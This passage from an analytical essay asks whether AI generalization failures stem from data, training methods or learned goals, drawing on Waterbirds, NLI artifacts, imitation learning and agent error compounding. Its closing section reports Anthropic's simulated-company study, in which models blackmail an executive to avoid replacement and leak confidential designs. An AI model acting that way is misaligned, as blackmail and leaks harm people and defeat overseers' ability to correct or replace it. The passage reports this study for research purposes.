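Later philosophers developed this observation into theories of causation. Douglas Gasking and Georg Henrik von Wright explained causes in terms of what people can do to produce an effect. Critics objected that earthquakes have causes nobody can control, and that "producing" an effect is already a causal idea. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward answered the first objection by defining causes without reference to human action. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, where the intervention affects Y only through X. Woodward accepted that this defines causation partly in causal terms, because he wanted to clarify causal claims rather than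 reduce them to something else.

By Woodward's standard, a successful data fix is good evidence that the data was a cause of the failure, if the fix changed nothing else. It doesn't show that the data was the only cause or that it was defective, just as relieving a headache with aspirin doesn't show that the headache began with a lack of aspirin.

On Waterbirds, part of the improvement credited to changing the data came from the choice of training settings. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on the same 4,795 pictures, without any balancing, and changed only the settings. Worst-group accuracy was 60.0% with standard settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. In later papers, Kirichenko's team reported an unbalanced baseline of 74.9%, and Idrissi's team reported 85.5%. Idrissi's team had tried 50 combinations of settings and kept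 the one with the best worst-group accuracy in validation. Choosing settings carefully therefore seems to achieve more than half of the improvement from 74.9% to 92.9%, with no change to the training set. One could fairly object that this method still depends on data, because it uses a labeled validation set to choose the settings.

Sagawa's team also found a case in which a data fix worked only alongside another change. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. The data fix was to count whichever group had the highest loss at the time more heavily in training. The other change was the strong penalty on large weights, which stops a network from fitting every training picture. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

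| | Standard penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighting | 41.1% | 37.8% |
| More weight on the worst group | 41.1% | 86.7% |

With the standard penalty, the network fits nearly every training picture, so the loss is close to zero for every group and the groups' weights hardly matter. With the strong penalty, the network has to get some pictures wrong, and the weights influence which ones. Idrissi and colleagues point to a theorem for the simplest case, in which a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly. Training without any penalty then leads to the same classifier whatever positive weights the examples have.

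Suppose one practitioner has always used the strong penalty. When they add reweighting, accuracy rises from 37.8% to 86.7%, and they conclude that the data was unbalanced. A second practitioner has always reweighted the groups. When they add the strong penalty, accuracy rises from 41.1% to 86.7%, and they conclude that the network was overfitting. Both end up with the same classifier and have equally good evidence, but they blame different causes because they started from different habits.

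A successful data fix doesn't prove that the data was at fault, because fixes that don't touch the training data can also work. Puli's team fixed a shortcut by changing the loss function, and Jalal's team reduced PULSE's bias by changing the algorithm. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that editing a trained network, using only ten cleaned samples, substantially reduced its reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds. If fixing a failure proved that whatever was changed was at fault, these results would prove that the loss function, the algorithm and the weights were at fault.

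### What a fix says about the three claims

A successful data fix directly supports the causal claim that different data would have prevented the failure. The evidence for this is strong on Waterbirds. It also extends beyond classifiers, since moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels changed what the agents pursued. But the fix may not show what was wrong with the original data. *Mind the Tail* (2026) describes an experiment that trained classifiers on subsets of Waterbirds with the same number of pictures from each group. Worst-group accuracy was 64.0% when the subset contained easy examples and 52.2% when it contained difficult ones. Someone who saw an improvement after balancing the groups might blame their proportions alone, even though the choice of pictures within each group also matters.

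The remedial claim gets weaker support, because a data fix can work without being the best fix. On Waterbirds, data fixes compare well because subsampling takes a few lines of code and makes training faster, and last-layer retraining takes little computing time. On UrbanCars, the comparison depends on whether the developer has labels for both cues and can accept the loss of overall accuracy.

A fix can work without anyone knowing what the network learned, so its success doesn't support the sufficiency claim. Zaazou and Thomas tested this directly. They pasted each bird onto many random backgrounds and trained their model to give all the resulting pictures the same internal representation, which the model had computed beforehand by averaging over backgrounds. They trained a second model on exactly the same pictures, with the same amount of computing, to predict the labels in the usual way.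 When the main training set contained no mismatched pictures, the first model reached 92.7% and the second 76.8%. The new pictures helped both models, but the 16-point difference came from the training objective. On a task of classifying people's gender with some mismatched pictures available, however, the second model did slightly better (76.2% against 75.8%).

Last-layer retraining also shows why it can be worth looking inside the network. A developer who looked only at the group counts in Waterbirds might decide to collect more images of waterbirds on land. Kirichenko's team tested the network on grey backgrounds and learned that it could already recognize those birds, and that adjusting one layer would be enough.

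### When a working fix is enough

A practitioner can reply that engineering only needs a fix that works reliably. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. If a balanced dataset produces a classifier that recognizes the cows, it may not matter whether the old one failed because of its training photographs or its loss function.

This is a good reply when the developer can test the classifier under the conditions in which it will be used. If it will be used only on farms and beaches, and the developer can collect a fair sample of labeled pictures from both, the guarantee behind test scores applies to the new test set, whatever rule the classifier has learned. The same is true of Waterbirds, whose test set contains every combination of bird and background. Knowing how the network works might still lead to an easier fix, but the developer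 doesn't need that knowledge to predict the error rate.

The reply is much weaker when the developer can't list the conditions that matter. Suppose a developer of the UrbanCars classifier knows about the backgrounds but has never thought about the objects. After balancing the backgrounds, the developer measures 92.6% accuracy on the usual mixture and no drop on unusual backgrounds, so the fix appears to have worked. But the drop on unusual objects has grown from 11 points to 36, and few of the test pictures would show this because 95% of them contain the usual object. To find the problem, the developer would have to test what the new classifier relies on, for example by covering parts of the picture to see when the label changes.

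A fix that has passed its tests may also stop working when the developer changes the network. Wang's larger network relied less on zebra frequencies and more on airliner frequencies than the smaller one, though both trained on the same ten categories. A developer who had checked only the zebras before upgrading would have seen an improvement and missed the greater reliance on airliner frequencies.

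## Do publication incentives favor the data explanation?

The fourth reason, unlike the first three, depends on which papers are easiest to publish. A researcher who suspects a flaw in a public dataset can download the data, measure the flaw and repeat the test on other datasets. There is no standard benchmark for showing that a model has learned the wrong goal, and Langosco's team had to modify existing games such as CoinRun. Reviewers may also object to anthropomorphism, treating a machine as if it had a human mind. If this is right, researchers will publish more about dataset flaws than about learned goals, whatever actually causes the failures, and practitioners who learn from their papers will look for dataset flaws.

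### Predicting the answer from half the question

A well-known study of language data shows how little work such a paper can take. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done little better than always choosing the most common label. They also retested three leading models separately on the examples this classifier got right and those it got wrong. The table includes the best of the three.

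| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Classifier that sees only the hypothesis | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Best full model, all test examples | 86.5% | 77.0% |
| Best full model, where the simple classifier was right | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Best full model, where the simple classifier was wrong | 72.7% | 64.1% |

The crowd workers had used shortcuts of their own. To contradict a premise, they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or put a cat in a scene that had dogs. To write a sentence that followed from the premise, they replaced its words with more general ones, such as "animal" and "outdoors". They may have copied this from the example in SNLI's instructions, which made the same kind of substitution.

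Gururangan's team needed only public datasets, an off-the-shelf classifier and existing models. The gap between the last two rows probably overstates the effect somewhat, because examples that a simple classifier gets wrong may also be harder for other reasons. But the classifier's accuracy when given only the hypothesis is hard to dispute, and other researchers found similar patterns in several inference datasets at about the same time.

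Many papers followed, some of which built harder datasets, either by filtering out examples that a model could solve too easily or by collecting new ones over several rounds in which annotators tried to fool the latest model. *HypoNLI* (2020) notes that better annotation takes more time and money, and instead tries discarding examples and changing the training method. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) also changes the training. One of its methods adds a classifier that guesses the label from the hypothesis, then adjusts the main network to make that guess harder. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same kind of flaw in examples written by language models.

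Work on SNLI itself was still appearing in 2026, when *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reported that removing its correction for these patterns lowered accuracy by 0.20 percentage points. The gain from the correction is small, but the ordinary SNLI test is poorly suited to showing a larger one because the patterns still help there.

A flaw in one dataset can therefore lead to years of papers, including some about training methods. This supports the first half of the hypothesis, at least for this dataset. It doesn't show that the diagnosis was wrong or that a better explanation went unpublished.

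### Why data work can still have low status

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) found in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* that working on data has low prestige, which one might not expect if incentives favored the data explanation. They interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked on high-stakes applications such as cancer diagnosis and landslide detection. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data compounds and causes harm later, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. In one kind of case, developers trained models on clean images to detect eye disease, and the models failed in use when images had small specks of dust on them.

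The interviewees said that data work was slow and largely unrewarded, while work on models led to publications, citations and jobs. Clients were reluctant to pay for good data. Some practitioners tried to improve performance by adjusting training settings rather than the data.

The 92% figure is weak evidence of how often failures come from data rather than other causes. The interviewers asked about data quality but had no matching set of questions about models. Many participants also worked where little digital data existed, and about three quarters had to collect data from scratch. The study is better evidence about incentives, since the interviewers asked about those directly.

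The two findings are compatible because diagnosing a dataset is very different work from building one. Gururangan's team could test SNLI without collecting any new sentences, while one practitioner in India who studied water use had to dig up the ground and cut into pipes to install sensors. Researchers can therefore gain from finding fault with a dataset while having little reason to collect a better one. *HypoNLI*, for example, traces the problem to how people wrote the examples but looks for a remedy in training because new annotation is expensive.

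Many practitioners who build products never publish, so publication incentives could affect them only indirectly, for example through courses and tools. Sambasivan's interviewees said their courses focused on models and used clean toy datasets. This makes it less likely that they learned to suspect the data because of academic incentives, although Ng's guide does teach a version of that lesson.

### What dataset tracks have changed

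NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, which gave people who build datasets a recognized place to publish them. According to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), submissions rose from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. The track accepted 25.3% of papers in 2024, almost the same as the main track's 25.8%.

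The track mostly rewards new datasets. In 2025, NeurIPS found that 84% of the track's accepted papers introduced them as part of a benchmark or evaluation. Few submissions used an optional format for recording how the data was collected and what biases it might have. Of 155 reviewers who answered a survey, 11% had not looked at the datasets directly. The status problem also hasn't entirely gone away. The track's organizers, Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues, acknowledged in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that algorithmic innovation "often takes center stage". Lora Aroyo had also worked with Sambasivan on the interviews.

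For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" and said it would no longer treat datasets as "endpoints in themselves". Researchers who submit a dataset must explain what claims it can support. They can submit audits of existing datasets, but also reinforcement learning environments, negative results and analyses of how evaluations fail. A maze designed to reveal which of two goals an agent has learned seems to fit these rules, so the track may also make claims about learned goals easier to publish.

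### Do reviewers resist claims about goals?

The second half of the hypothesis has less evidence. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticized researchers for choosing suggestive technical terms, such as "curiosity", "fear" and "thought vectors". They objected that such terms carry connotations nobody has argued for. Once a term has a technical meaning, later researchers must either keep the misleading word or confuse readers by replacing it.

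Lipton and Steinhardt don't include "goal" among their examples, but it is open to the same objection, particularly under a definition that gives a classifier the goal of detecting snow. They didn't want to ban all such language, however, and they also criticized terms that the data explanation relies on. "Generalization" can mean doing well on the test set or doing well in a different population. "Covariate shift" properly means that the inputs change while the correct label for each input stays the same, but an influential paper used it for any change in the inputs' distribution. They also thought reviewers placed a high value on technical novelty, which would make it harder to publish either a plain audit of a dataset or a plain demonstration of a learned goal.

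Peer reviews would be more direct evidence, but the main papers on goal misgeneralization seem to have no public reviews. The reviews of two related NeurIPS papers are the closest substitute.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) is a theoretical paper about agents whose developers give them an incomplete objective, which is a different problem from learning the wrong goal. One reviewer "fundamentally" disagreed with the setup because it assumed an AI with general abilities, which no system then had, but raised the score after the researchers offered to frame the work as more near-term. Another reviewer wrote that long-term safety work should be publishable at NeurIPS without near-term examples. Most of the other criticism was about strong mathematical assumptions, and none of the four reviewers objected to anthropomorphism.

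*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) studies systems that learn by copying an expert. In one reviewer's example, a system learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard's turn signal. It predicts the human driver's actions well by using the signal, then fails when it has to drive by itself. This looks a lot like learning the wrong proxy, but the paper describes it in terms of causes and distribution shift. All three reviewers were enthusiastic, and two called the work important.

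The contrast fits the hypothesis, but only weakly. The second paper proposed a remedy and tested it in several environments, whereas the first had no experiments. NeurIPS also accepted both papers, so their reviews can't show why other papers were rejected.

The publication history of goal misgeneralization is mixed too. In 2022, at ICML, another major conference, Langosco and colleagues presented the problem as "a type of out-of-distribution robustness failure", a description familiar to anyone who studies distribution shift. Langosco and Sharkey had used almost the same description in a 2021 version, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, so it was probably not a concession to reviewers. Between the two versions, the name changed from "objective robustness failure" to "goal misgeneralization", which is more suggestive of a mind.

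Reviewers clearly don't exclude work on learned goals, since other conferences have accepted papers that discuss them openly. ICLR published a position paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann on how future systems might learn misaligned goals, and the Reinforcement Learning Conference published *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025). Dorn, Alex and Krueger observed in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (2023) that few researchers had worked on the topic, but that could be because the idea was new or the experiments were difficult.

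### How to measure the effect

Nobody appears to have measured whether publication incentives favor the data explanation. A first attempt could use OpenReview, a website that holds papers with their reviews, the researchers' replies and the final decisions. Shen and van der Schaar (2025) argue that researchers should make more use of it. For its 2026 conference alone, ICLR accepted 5,355 papers and rejected 8,408, based on 76,139 reviews.

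A researcher could collect submissions about models that fail under changed conditions. Readers who don't know which ones were accepted could then record whether each paper attributes the failure to the data, the training method or a learned goal, and the researcher could compare acceptance rates among papers with similar topics and experiments. But papers about goals might be weaker on average, and the comparison would miss any that researchers never wrote because they expected rejection.

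An experiment would deal with the first problem. Recruited reviewers would read the same short paper about an agent that runs past a coin, with identical methods and results. Half would get a version that attributes the failure to a spurious correlation in the training levels, and half a version that attributes it to a learned goal. Any systematic difference in scores would then come from the explanation. For a difference of $d$ standard deviations, the usual formula for the number of reviewers in each group (with 80% power at the 5% significance level) is

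$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}.$$

Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 reviewers per group. The experimenters could test whether the effect reaches practitioners by giving people who build products a set of papers that favors one explanation, then asking them to diagnose a new failure.

### Could the bias run the other way for agents?

For language-model agents, the incentives may favor the goal explanation. Laboratories publish system cards, reports on a new model's abilities and risks that often include tests for deception or sabotage. An agent that appears to pursue a hidden goal is a more striking result than one that misreads a file. But laboratories also have reasons to hold back, because an alarming result could put off customers or regulators. It isn't clear which pressure is stronger, and whether the goal claims are scientifically sound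 is a separate question.

Rohin Shah's comments show how selection can happen even in careful work. In *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, a page on the Alignment Forum, Kaufmann asks whether the examples in Shah's paper on goal misgeneralization took much "coaxing". Shah, answering from memory, says that two examples from existing systems took none, including the agent that followed a bot to colored spheres. He says a third took quite a lot of adjustment. In that example, an agent that needed shields during training kept collecting them in longer episodes, when it should have switched to apples.

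In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, Shah adds that the team tried many other things that were not good enough for the paper. For instance, they suspected that a language model trained to summarize news would invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but this seemed merely strange rather than a competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

Leaving out such cases was reasonable, because the paper set out to show that goal misgeneralization can happen, and a few clear examples are enough for that. The omission becomes a problem if readers use published examples to judge how common the failure is. Suppose a team tries 20 scenarios, and in each one an agent with no consistent goal has a 5% chance of looking as if it has one. The chance of at least one such result is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A reader needs to know about the other 19 scenarios to interpret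 that result.

A planned journal could change these incentives for alignment research. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, say in *an alignment journal coming soon* that they want to publish rigorous work that conferences might reject because it doesn't improve a benchmark score. They will begin mainly with theory. A reader suggested accepting experiments based on their design, before the results are known, but one of the organizers thought this was a low priority because foundational work is less vulnerable to publication bias. The journal has no plans yet to accept replications of experiments, although its editorial board could decide to.

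## What happens to the i.i.d. assumption when a system's actions shape its inputs?

Unlike a cow classifier, a program that steers a kart in a racing game influences its own inputs, because its steering affects what appears on the screen next. A different policy, or rule for choosing actions, would lead it into different situations, so there is no fixed deployment distribution for a developer to sample before choosing a policy. In the earlier breakdown of deployment error, this means that $Q$ now depends on $f$.

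When a tested classifier fails, a developer can look for differences between the training photographs and the world. This may not explain an agent's failure, because the agent's own actions may have shifted its inputs even if the world is exactly as it was during training.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can hurt the performance of a program that learns to act by copying an expert. The developer records what the expert saw and did, then trains a policy by ordinary supervised learning to predict the expert's action. Suppose the policy picks the wrong action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations the expert meets, and the task takes $T$ steps. If mistakes didn't affect later situations, we would expect $T\varepsilon$ of them.

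But a mistake can take the program somewhere the expert never went, where its training is little help. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong. The chance that it ever leaves the expert's path is at most $T\varepsilon$, and leaving the path can cost at most $T$ mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

$$T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon.$$

A program with an average error rate of 1% in the expert's situations can make 100 mistakes over 100 steps instead of 1. This happens only if its errors all fall on the first step, so that it always gets that step wrong but would get the expert's other 99 situations right. If the program instead has a 1% chance of error at every step and never recovers from its first mistake, it makes about 37 mistakes on average.

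| Expected mistakes at a 1% error rate | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have no aftereffects | 0.1 | 1 |
| Equal risk at every step, no recovery | 0.5 | 37 |
| Worst case | 1 | 100 |

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer a kart from a person's laps. Its error on held-out images was close to its training error, so it passed the usual test, yet it failed three or four times per lap. More laps from the same driver didn't help. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. The paper reports the same problem in Super Mario Bros., where the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the program never learned how to get unstuck when it ended up right against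 one, as it often did.

One can call the missing recoveries a gap in the data, like the missing cows on beaches, but this gap depends on the program's own mistakes. The driver drove well and the recorded actions were right. A program that made different mistakes would have needed different examples.

The quadratic growth is a worst case, and on many tasks the imitator's shortfall grows more slowly. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster, Block and Misra, questions the common view that plain imitation has to scale this badly. In its experiments, the shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task.

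### When a prediction changes the outcome

A system can also change its own data without taking long sequences of actions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. If the model rates someone as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of borrowers and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's average loss in use is its performative risk:

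$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Changing the model therefore changes both its predictions and the data on which they will be judged.

The standard fix is to retrain on newer data, which often works. Perdomo's team proved that, for well-behaved loss functions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if changes to the model have a small enough effect on the data. If the effect is too strong, retraining may never settle. In one toy example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Each retrained model correctly fits the outcome in the latest data, but using the model changes that outcome, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

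Even a stable model may not have the lowest error. In another of their examples, a coin's odds shift toward the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the forecast's distance above 50%. A forecast of 70% raises the chance to 74%, so retraining raises the forecast too, until both reach 75%. Yet the forecast with the smallest average squared error is about 83%, even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable.

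### A learner that makes its own task easier

Whether a learner will exploit such an opportunity depends partly on how it learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a simple prediction problem. At each step, the learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now in return for an easier problem later.

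Ordinary training, which adjusts the guesses to reduce the current error, almost never led to this trick. Krueger's team then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often made the high guess, even though the loss function and the prediction problem had not changed. One likely reason is that the selection step compared learners after their earlier guesses had taken effect, so it favored those that had made their own task easier.

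Something similar happened in a simulated news service. Population-based training produced accurate recommendations sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own influence, worked as a remedy on the number-guessing problem but not in the news service.

This is another difficulty for the sufficiency claim, because a developer with a complete description of the prediction problem, including how each guess affects the next number, still could not tell from it whether the learner will use the trick.

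### Adding the learner's own situations to the data

Defenders of the data explanation have a good answer to compounding errors, which is to collect data in the situations the learner reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell call their method for this DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developer first trains a policy on the expert's recordings, then lets it drive. For every situation the policy reaches, the expert provides the action they would have taken. The developer adds these examples to the dataset, retrains the policy on all of it and repeats the process.

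If the policy's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, and each mistake adds at most $u$ to the cost of finishing the task with an expert in control, the total extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\varepsilon$. For 100 steps, a 1% error rate and mistakes that add at most 3 steps each, this bound is 3 instead of 100. With about a thousand new examples per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

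DAgger changes only the training data and keeps the supervised learning method the same. This strongly supports the claims that data causes generalization failures and that changing the data can fix them, at least where an expert is available. But the developer can't assemble the dataset in advance, because the current policy determines which situations need labels.

Developers of language-model agents use the same idea. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) lets a weaker model begin a task and a stronger one finish it, then trains the weaker model on the result. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between a weaker and a stronger model within a task and gradually reduces the stronger model's share. The two small agents trained this way solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified,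 a set of real software issues, 3.9 and 3.6 points better than the best alternative training method. That alternative also trains the weaker model on situations it reached itself, so the gain probably comes from the stronger model helping it reach useful ones. Reinforcement learning also trains an agent on situations it has reached itself, but often with only one success-or-failure signal for the whole task.

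All these methods need a place where the agent can safely make mistakes, and DAgger also needs an expert who can label every situation the agent reaches. They work less well in three kinds of case:

- **Irreversible actions.** If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, an expert has no good next action to recommend. The cost $u$ can then be as large as $T$, and the bound goes back to $T^2\varepsilon$.
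- **Rare situations.** To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 runs, a developer needs about 30,000 runs.
- **Very long tasks.** The theory behind DAgger calls for a number of training rounds roughly proportional to the length of the task, and each round takes longer too.

Training an agent on situations it reaches itself removes only the distribution shift that the agent causes. CoinRun agents trained this way still ran past the coin when researchers moved it.

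### How errors build up in long tasks

Language-model agents now work on tasks with hundreds of steps, so even a small error rate matters. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and any error makes the task fail, the chance of finishing $T$ steps is $p^T$. At 99% per step, this chance falls below half after 69 steps and is 37% after 100. At 99.9%, it doesn't fall below half until 693 steps, so a small improvement in reliability makes much longer tasks possible.

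Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of these models had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

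Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more likely the model was to give another at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but errors in the record still made them more likely to err. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected by earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

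This resembles the kart drifting off the track, but the mechanism may differ. The kart's program fails because the view from the edge is unfamiliar, whereas Sinha's team suspects that a language model continues the pattern of its own errors. Removing the earlier turns from the model's input reduced the problem without new training data.

The evidence from realistic tasks is less exact. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of them looked similar, though they acknowledge that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an early slip, such as a missing filter in a database query, can remain in an agent's notes and distort all later work based on it. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested agents in a survival game and found that most eventually recovered when the game reported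 an error, but were much worse at remembering details and final steps when nothing prompted them. In terms of DAgger's bound, a visible mistake is often easy to recover from, but an unnoticed one can spoil the rest of the task.

It is still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a person. If so, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, the tasks with 80% success were only a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord later concluded that the risk declines during a task.

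*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data behind this conclusion can't support it. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half 50%. The average risk falls from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second because more of the hard tasks have already failed, even though the risk within each task stays constant. Zhao instead compared repeated runs of the same task. For five leading models, the risk appeared to rise during a task in one version of METR's data, but in a newer version the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Zhao also warns that the risk could appear to rise if human time is a poor measure of a task's difficulty for AI.

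Agents are taking on longer tasks even though their errors compound. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded half the time on software tasks about 5 hours long, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, did so on tasks about 12 hours long (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker on tasks that require judgment.

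### Testing whole runs instead of steps

Treating each run, rather than each step, as one example partly restores the i.i.d. assumption. The steps within a run depend on one another, but whole runs of a fixed agent can be independent if the developer draws the tasks at random and resets the environment each time. If the tasks the agent gets in deployment come from the same source, the usual guarantee for test scores applies to its success rate, even when errors compound within a run.

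The margin of 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 test photographs grows to almost 14 for 100 test runs, and even 100 runs may be impractical if each takes a day. The runs also stop being i.i.d. if the agent's work changes later tasks, as the bank's predictions change its borrowers.

The first reason for suspecting the dataset weakens most when the developer has tested an agent only on an expert's recorded steps. If the agent scores well on that test and then fails in use, compounding errors are an obvious explanation, even if every example is correct and nothing outside the agent has changed. If the agent has passed a large test on whole runs and then fails in use, it is again reasonable to suspect a change in the tasks or their surroundings, much as it is for a classifier.

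None of this shows that the agent has a goal. The kart's program leaves the track because it can't steer well near the edge, which is a capability failure. By MacDermott's measure, a system can't have a goal about something it can't affect, and a system that acts on the world can meet this condition. But in Krueger's experiment, both kinds of learner could affect the next number, and the ones with ordinary training almost never used that ability.

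## Do language-model agents have goals that data alone does not describe?

A language model learns to predict how texts continue, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and finish tasks. As an agent, it also sends messages, runs programs and reads the results. Someone who wants to predict its behavior can describe it as pursuing X and expect the action that best achieves X, or describe it as imitating text like Y and expect whatever usually comes next in such text.

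Suppose an agent has to book a flight and the airline's website is down. An agent that pursues the booking should try another seller, while one that imitates transcripts of polite assistants may apologize and suggest trying again later. The formal test for goal-directed behavior also compares explanations by how well they predict actions, but it is harder to apply to language models than to maze agents because language models train on text full of people pursuing goals. An agent that imitates a determined travel agent will try another seller too.

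The two descriptions still predict different behavior. An agent with a goal should keep pursuing it when irrelevant wording changes, try new methods when the old ones fail, and pursue it in any task where it is at stake. An agent that is imitating text should change its behavior with the wording, stick to familiar methods, and stop acting as if it had the goal when the task no longer resembles that text.

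### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of "Alex", an agent that oversees email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval. In the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, Anthropic told Alex that its primary goal was to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shared this outlook. They also showed that Johnson was having an affair.

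Nobody told the models to blackmail Johnson, but the researchers wrote the emails to make blackmail look like the only option. Colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive was unreachable, and Johnson's likely successors held the same views. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Johnson in 96 of 100 runs.

Anthropic then tested the two possible motives separately. To test the threat alone, it assigned Alex no goal and described the replacement as a better system with the same priorities. To test the goal conflict alone, it guaranteed that Alex would not be replaced and offered a different harmful option, leaking confidential designs to a rival firm that shared Alex's goal. The table gives results for eight of the models.

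| Model | Blackmail, goal conflict and threat | Blackmail, threat only | Leak, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

When there was neither a conflict nor a threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked anything, in a single run. The conflict and the threat therefore caused the behavior, and either one alone was enough for some models.

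The rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and at the time it knew of no such case outside simulations. It also acknowledges that mentioning the affair alongside the shutdown may have encouraged the models to use it, by suggesting that it was there to be used.

### Who supplied the goal?

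In every run with the "American interests" goal, the researchers had supplied that goal. These runs show what a model will do for a goal it is given, but they don't cleanly show that training gave it one. When Anthropic tried eight different goals on Claude Opus 4, all of them led to some leaks. The model leaked in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests and in 60% when its goal was to share benefits globally, although the two goals conflict. One has to read the prompt to know which of these goals the agent would pursue, because a full account of the training data, or of what the model had learned to want, wouldn't reveal it.

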